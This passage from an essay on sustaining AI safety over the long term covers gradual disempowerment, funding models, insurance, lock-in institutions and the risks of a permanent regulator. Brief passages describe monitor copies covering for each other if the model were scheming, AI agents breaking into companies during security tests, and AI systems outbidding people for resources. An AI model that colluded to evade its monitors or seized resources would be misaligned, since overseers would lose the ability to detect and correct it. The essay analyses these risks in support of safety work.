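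In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people get richer while AI systems make more and more of the decisions, and the prosperity hides the change. In the more extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can't meet their basic needs. The researchers offer some proposals but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing such outcomes. Carlsmith doesn't count power that people hand over voluntarily as a loss of control, so developers could solve the alignment problem as he defines it and still not prevent them.

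One reply is that governments could redistribute the gains. Suppose a country produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. AI then doubles output and cuts the wage share to 10%, so wages fall to 20. Bringing workers back to 60 would take a transfer of 40, or 20% of output, every year. A country twice as rich could afford that. But the people paying for the transfer would hold most of the economic power, and the people receiving it couldn't threaten to stop work, so it would depend on elections continuing to matter.

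Aligned AI might help citizens notice the problem and organise against it. But it would help the owners too, and those with the most computing power would get the most help.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. A long interruption would give people time to change tax and ownership laws. But the pressure would return when progress resumed, so this objection casts more doubt on the predicted speed of the change than on the mechanism.

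### Permanent but ordinary

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect safety work to continue indefinitely, but to be ordinary and affordable. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which spread slowly because organisations had to change how they worked. They think people can keep AI under control with familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They expect a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling AI, much as many workers moved into operating machines when machines took over physical labour.

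On this view, companies would pay for much of the safety work because unreliable AI is bad for business. Self-driving taxis provide some evidence for this. Cruise, which General Motors owned, lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year, while Cruise's rival Waymo kept expanding.

Self-interest is a weaker motive when a catastrophe would hurt everyone. The argument also assumes that AI gains power over the world slowly, as businesses adopt it. But in 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies during security tests, before any business had adopted them for that purpose.

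The costs measured so far are consistent with both views. Anthropic's classifiers for catching misuse add about 1% to its computing, which is an ordinary expense, while OpenAI's monitoring of its internal work adds about 20%. If OpenAI's figure falls as Anthropic's did, Narayanan and Kapoor's description of a permanent cost will look more convincing.

### Making a permanent cost payable

People are more likely to keep paying for AI safety if they don't have to decide to do so every year. If a safety programme needs a vote to renew it each year, and each vote has a 10% chance of failing, the programme has a 12% chance of lasting 20 years. If it instead continues until politicians vote to end it, and there is a 1% chance each year that they do, it has an 82% chance of lasting that long.

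A law can stay in force while officials stop enforcing it. American environmental laws partly solve this problem by letting citizens sue polluters, and sometimes the regulator, when officials fail to act. An AI safety law could give the same right to people who live with the risk, so that enforcement didn't depend on one agency staying interested. To use that right, they would need to know what companies were doing, so the law would also have to require public reporting.

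The Dutch have paid a permanent safety cost for centuries. Much of the Netherlands would flood without dykes, and no invention is likely to change that. Regional water boards, some dating from the 13th century, maintain the dykes. They hold their own elections and collect their own taxes, so dykes don't compete with schools and hospitals for money. Even so, the dykes still had known weaknesses in 1953, when a storm broke through them and killed more than 1,800 people. The government then greatly strengthened the defences and later wrote safety standards for them into law.

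A fee on use can make funding grow with the danger. Passengers in the United States pay a security fee of $5.60 for each one-way flight, so more flying brings in more money. A fee on the computing power that AI companies use could work the same way. But in 2013 Congress directed part of the airline fee towards the budget deficit, so even a dedicated fee can be spent on other things.

People can also be tempted to stop paying into a fund once it looks full. American banks pay into a fund that compensates customers when a bank fails. From 1996 to 2006, when banks could most easily have paid, the law largely stopped the government from charging healthy banks because the fund had reached its target size. By the end of 2009, after the financial crisis, the fund was about $21 billion in deficit.

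Insurance gives someone a financial reason to keep paying attention to a danger. In 1866, when steam boilers often exploded, businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, founded a company that both inspected boilers and insured them. An AI insurer could do the same. If a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion of damage, a fair annual premium is $10 million. If better monitoring halves the risk and the insurer can verify this, the premium falls by $5 million. The monitoring then pays for itself if it costs less than that each year, even after many years without an accident.

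Insurers compete too, though, and they tend to cut prices after years without large claims. They also can't cover the worst disasters. A 1% yearly chance of $10 trillion in damage would call for a premium of $100 billion a year, and no insurer could pay the claim. A government could charge developers that amount as a tax, which would give them the same reason to reduce the risk. But the government would need a reliable estimate of the risk, which nobody has.

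AI could do much of the monitoring without vigilance decay, and in Anthropic's test it already catches far more dangerous commands than people do. The permanent rules in the earlier example carried an 18% risk of catastrophe over a century. Suppose that AI monitors and secure funding cut the yearly chance of a lapse from 2% to 0.1%, and the length of each lapse from a year to a month. The risk over a century would then be about 0.09%, and would take nearly 23,000 years to reach 18%. This assumes that the monitors don't fail or turn against the people relying on them.

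### Institutions that could last for millions of years

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman took the idea of a lasting institution to its limit in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that an institution run by advanced AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Human institutions change because their members die, their successors interpret the rules differently, or rivals overthrow them. AI could remove these causes one by one:

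1. The founders record their goals in detail. Written rules leave room for argument, so they could also store AI systems, or emulations of human brains, that can judge new cases as the founders would have.
2. The institution keeps many copies of this record, compares them regularly and corrects any that differ from the majority.
3. AI systems that share the goals do the institution's work. They don't have to age or die, and the institution can copy them.
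4. Other AI systems check whether any of them has drifted from the original goals, and restore those that have from stored copies.
5. The institution spreads itself over many places, so that no local disaster can destroy it, and keeps enough power to defeat rebels and rivals.

The last step is the hardest politically. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suppose that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers would have to agree to create the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Permanent safety would therefore still require countries to coordinate on a very large scale once, at the start.

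The second step is the easiest. Suppose a stored binary digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in each copy every year, and that the institution keeps 15 copies and restores the majority version once a year. A mistake lasts only if the digit flips in at least eight copies in the same year. For a record a million digits long, the chance of even one lasting mistake in a billion years is below 1 in 100,000. This assumes that the copies fail independently, and whoever controls the comparison could change all the copies at once.

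Keeping an AI's goals fixed while it learned would be harder. If the goals were in a separate part of the system, new knowledge might not change them. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, which experience changes, and AI values may be too. The institution could reset its AIs whenever they drifted, but then they would lose some of what they had learned. It could also forbid any reasoning that might change its goals, including most philosophy. But people often have to answer philosophical questions to decide how to use a new technology safely, so the ban could make the institution worse at preventing disasters.

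Holden Karnofsky had earlier argued that advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, on his blog Cold Takes, he called this a weak point in his case because he had only some informal notes by Riedel to support it, not a detailed technical report. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since made a much fuller argument, though nobody can test a claim about millions of years. A safety agency would need only a small part of the stability they describe, since outlasting public attention by several decades would already be an improvement.

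People could build such an institution only once they had AI they trusted to run it. By then they would have solved much of the alignment problem, so lock-in can't replace the expensive safety work of the transition window. It could only help keep up whatever work is still needed afterwards.

### The dangers of permanence

A lasting institution would also preserve its founders' mistakes. For decades, builders and governments used asbestos to protect buildings and ships from fire. When the evidence that it caused deadly lung disease became overwhelming, they could change the rules. An institution designed to resist any change in its goals might treat such a correction as an attack.

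The earlier figures give a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose the founders of an automated institution might write rules so bad that living under them forever would be as bad as a catastrophe. If ordinary rules carry an 18% risk of catastrophe over a century, the automated ones are better only if the chance of such a mistake is below about 18%. If people keep improving the ordinary rules, so that the risk halves every decade, that chance has to be below about 3%. The case for locking rules in is therefore weakest if people can learn from experience.

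Governments could make a few principles very hard to change and the rest easier to change. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would remove the protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy, but two-thirds majorities in both chambers can change most other parts. An AI treaty could similarly protect the duty to prevent a catastrophe and the independence of inspectors, while letting governments revise the technical limits.

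Companies also have a long time to influence a permanent regulator. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to restrain the railways, but the commission later protected railways and trucking companies from competition. Congress didn't abolish it until 1995. Leading AI companies might likewise come to favour strict rules that newcomers couldn't afford to follow.

Some ways of securing funding add to this danger. The American drug regulator gets almost half its budget from company fees, which it negotiates with the companies every five years. A fee on computing power would give an AI regulator a reason not to slow the industry down, because doing so would reduce the regulator's income. Kulveit and colleagues have the same worry about states that depend on AI profits. An endowment would avoid this problem. At a return of 3% above inflation, $33 billion invested once would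 pay $1 billion a year forever, but the income wouldn't grow with the danger, and a government short of money might take the fund.

A regulator with enough power to prevent every catastrophe would be dangerous. Christiano once imagined a single agency with sole access to technology developed after 1950. It could prevent anyone else from building powerful computers by guarding factories and watching for large criminal groups, without spying on everybody. He compared this to how governments control nuclear technology. Critics asked how anyone could remove the agency from power when everybody else had only older tools. Christiano replied that he was describing a possibility, not recommending it, and that a democracy can enforce laws without becoming a dictatorship. But democratic governments need the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order, while an agency staffed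 by AI might not need any of them.

The monitors would also need monitoring. If they were all copies of one model, a trick that fooled one would fool them all, and the copies might cover for each other if the model were scheming. Governments could use models from several developers and plant fake violations to see whether the monitors reported them. People would still have to check the results, and they tend to check less when a system rarely fails.

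Carlsmith objects to seeking permanent safety at all, because he sees it as an attempt to control the future too tightly. He writes that "It is not for us to solve the whole future", and he applies this to indirect solutions too, which try to guarantee that later people or AI systems will make the right choices. He also worries that AIs might be moral patients, beings whose interests matter in their own right. If they are, a permanent institution might confine, alter and delete them forever for human benefit.

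One answer is that future generations gain nothing from their freedom if a catastrophe prevents them from existing. Carlsmith wants to prevent that catastrophe too, but he would leave it to better-advised people to decide how much to make permanent. His approach fits best with laws and funds that continue unless a later majority ends them. These would therefore give less protection than a locked-in institution.
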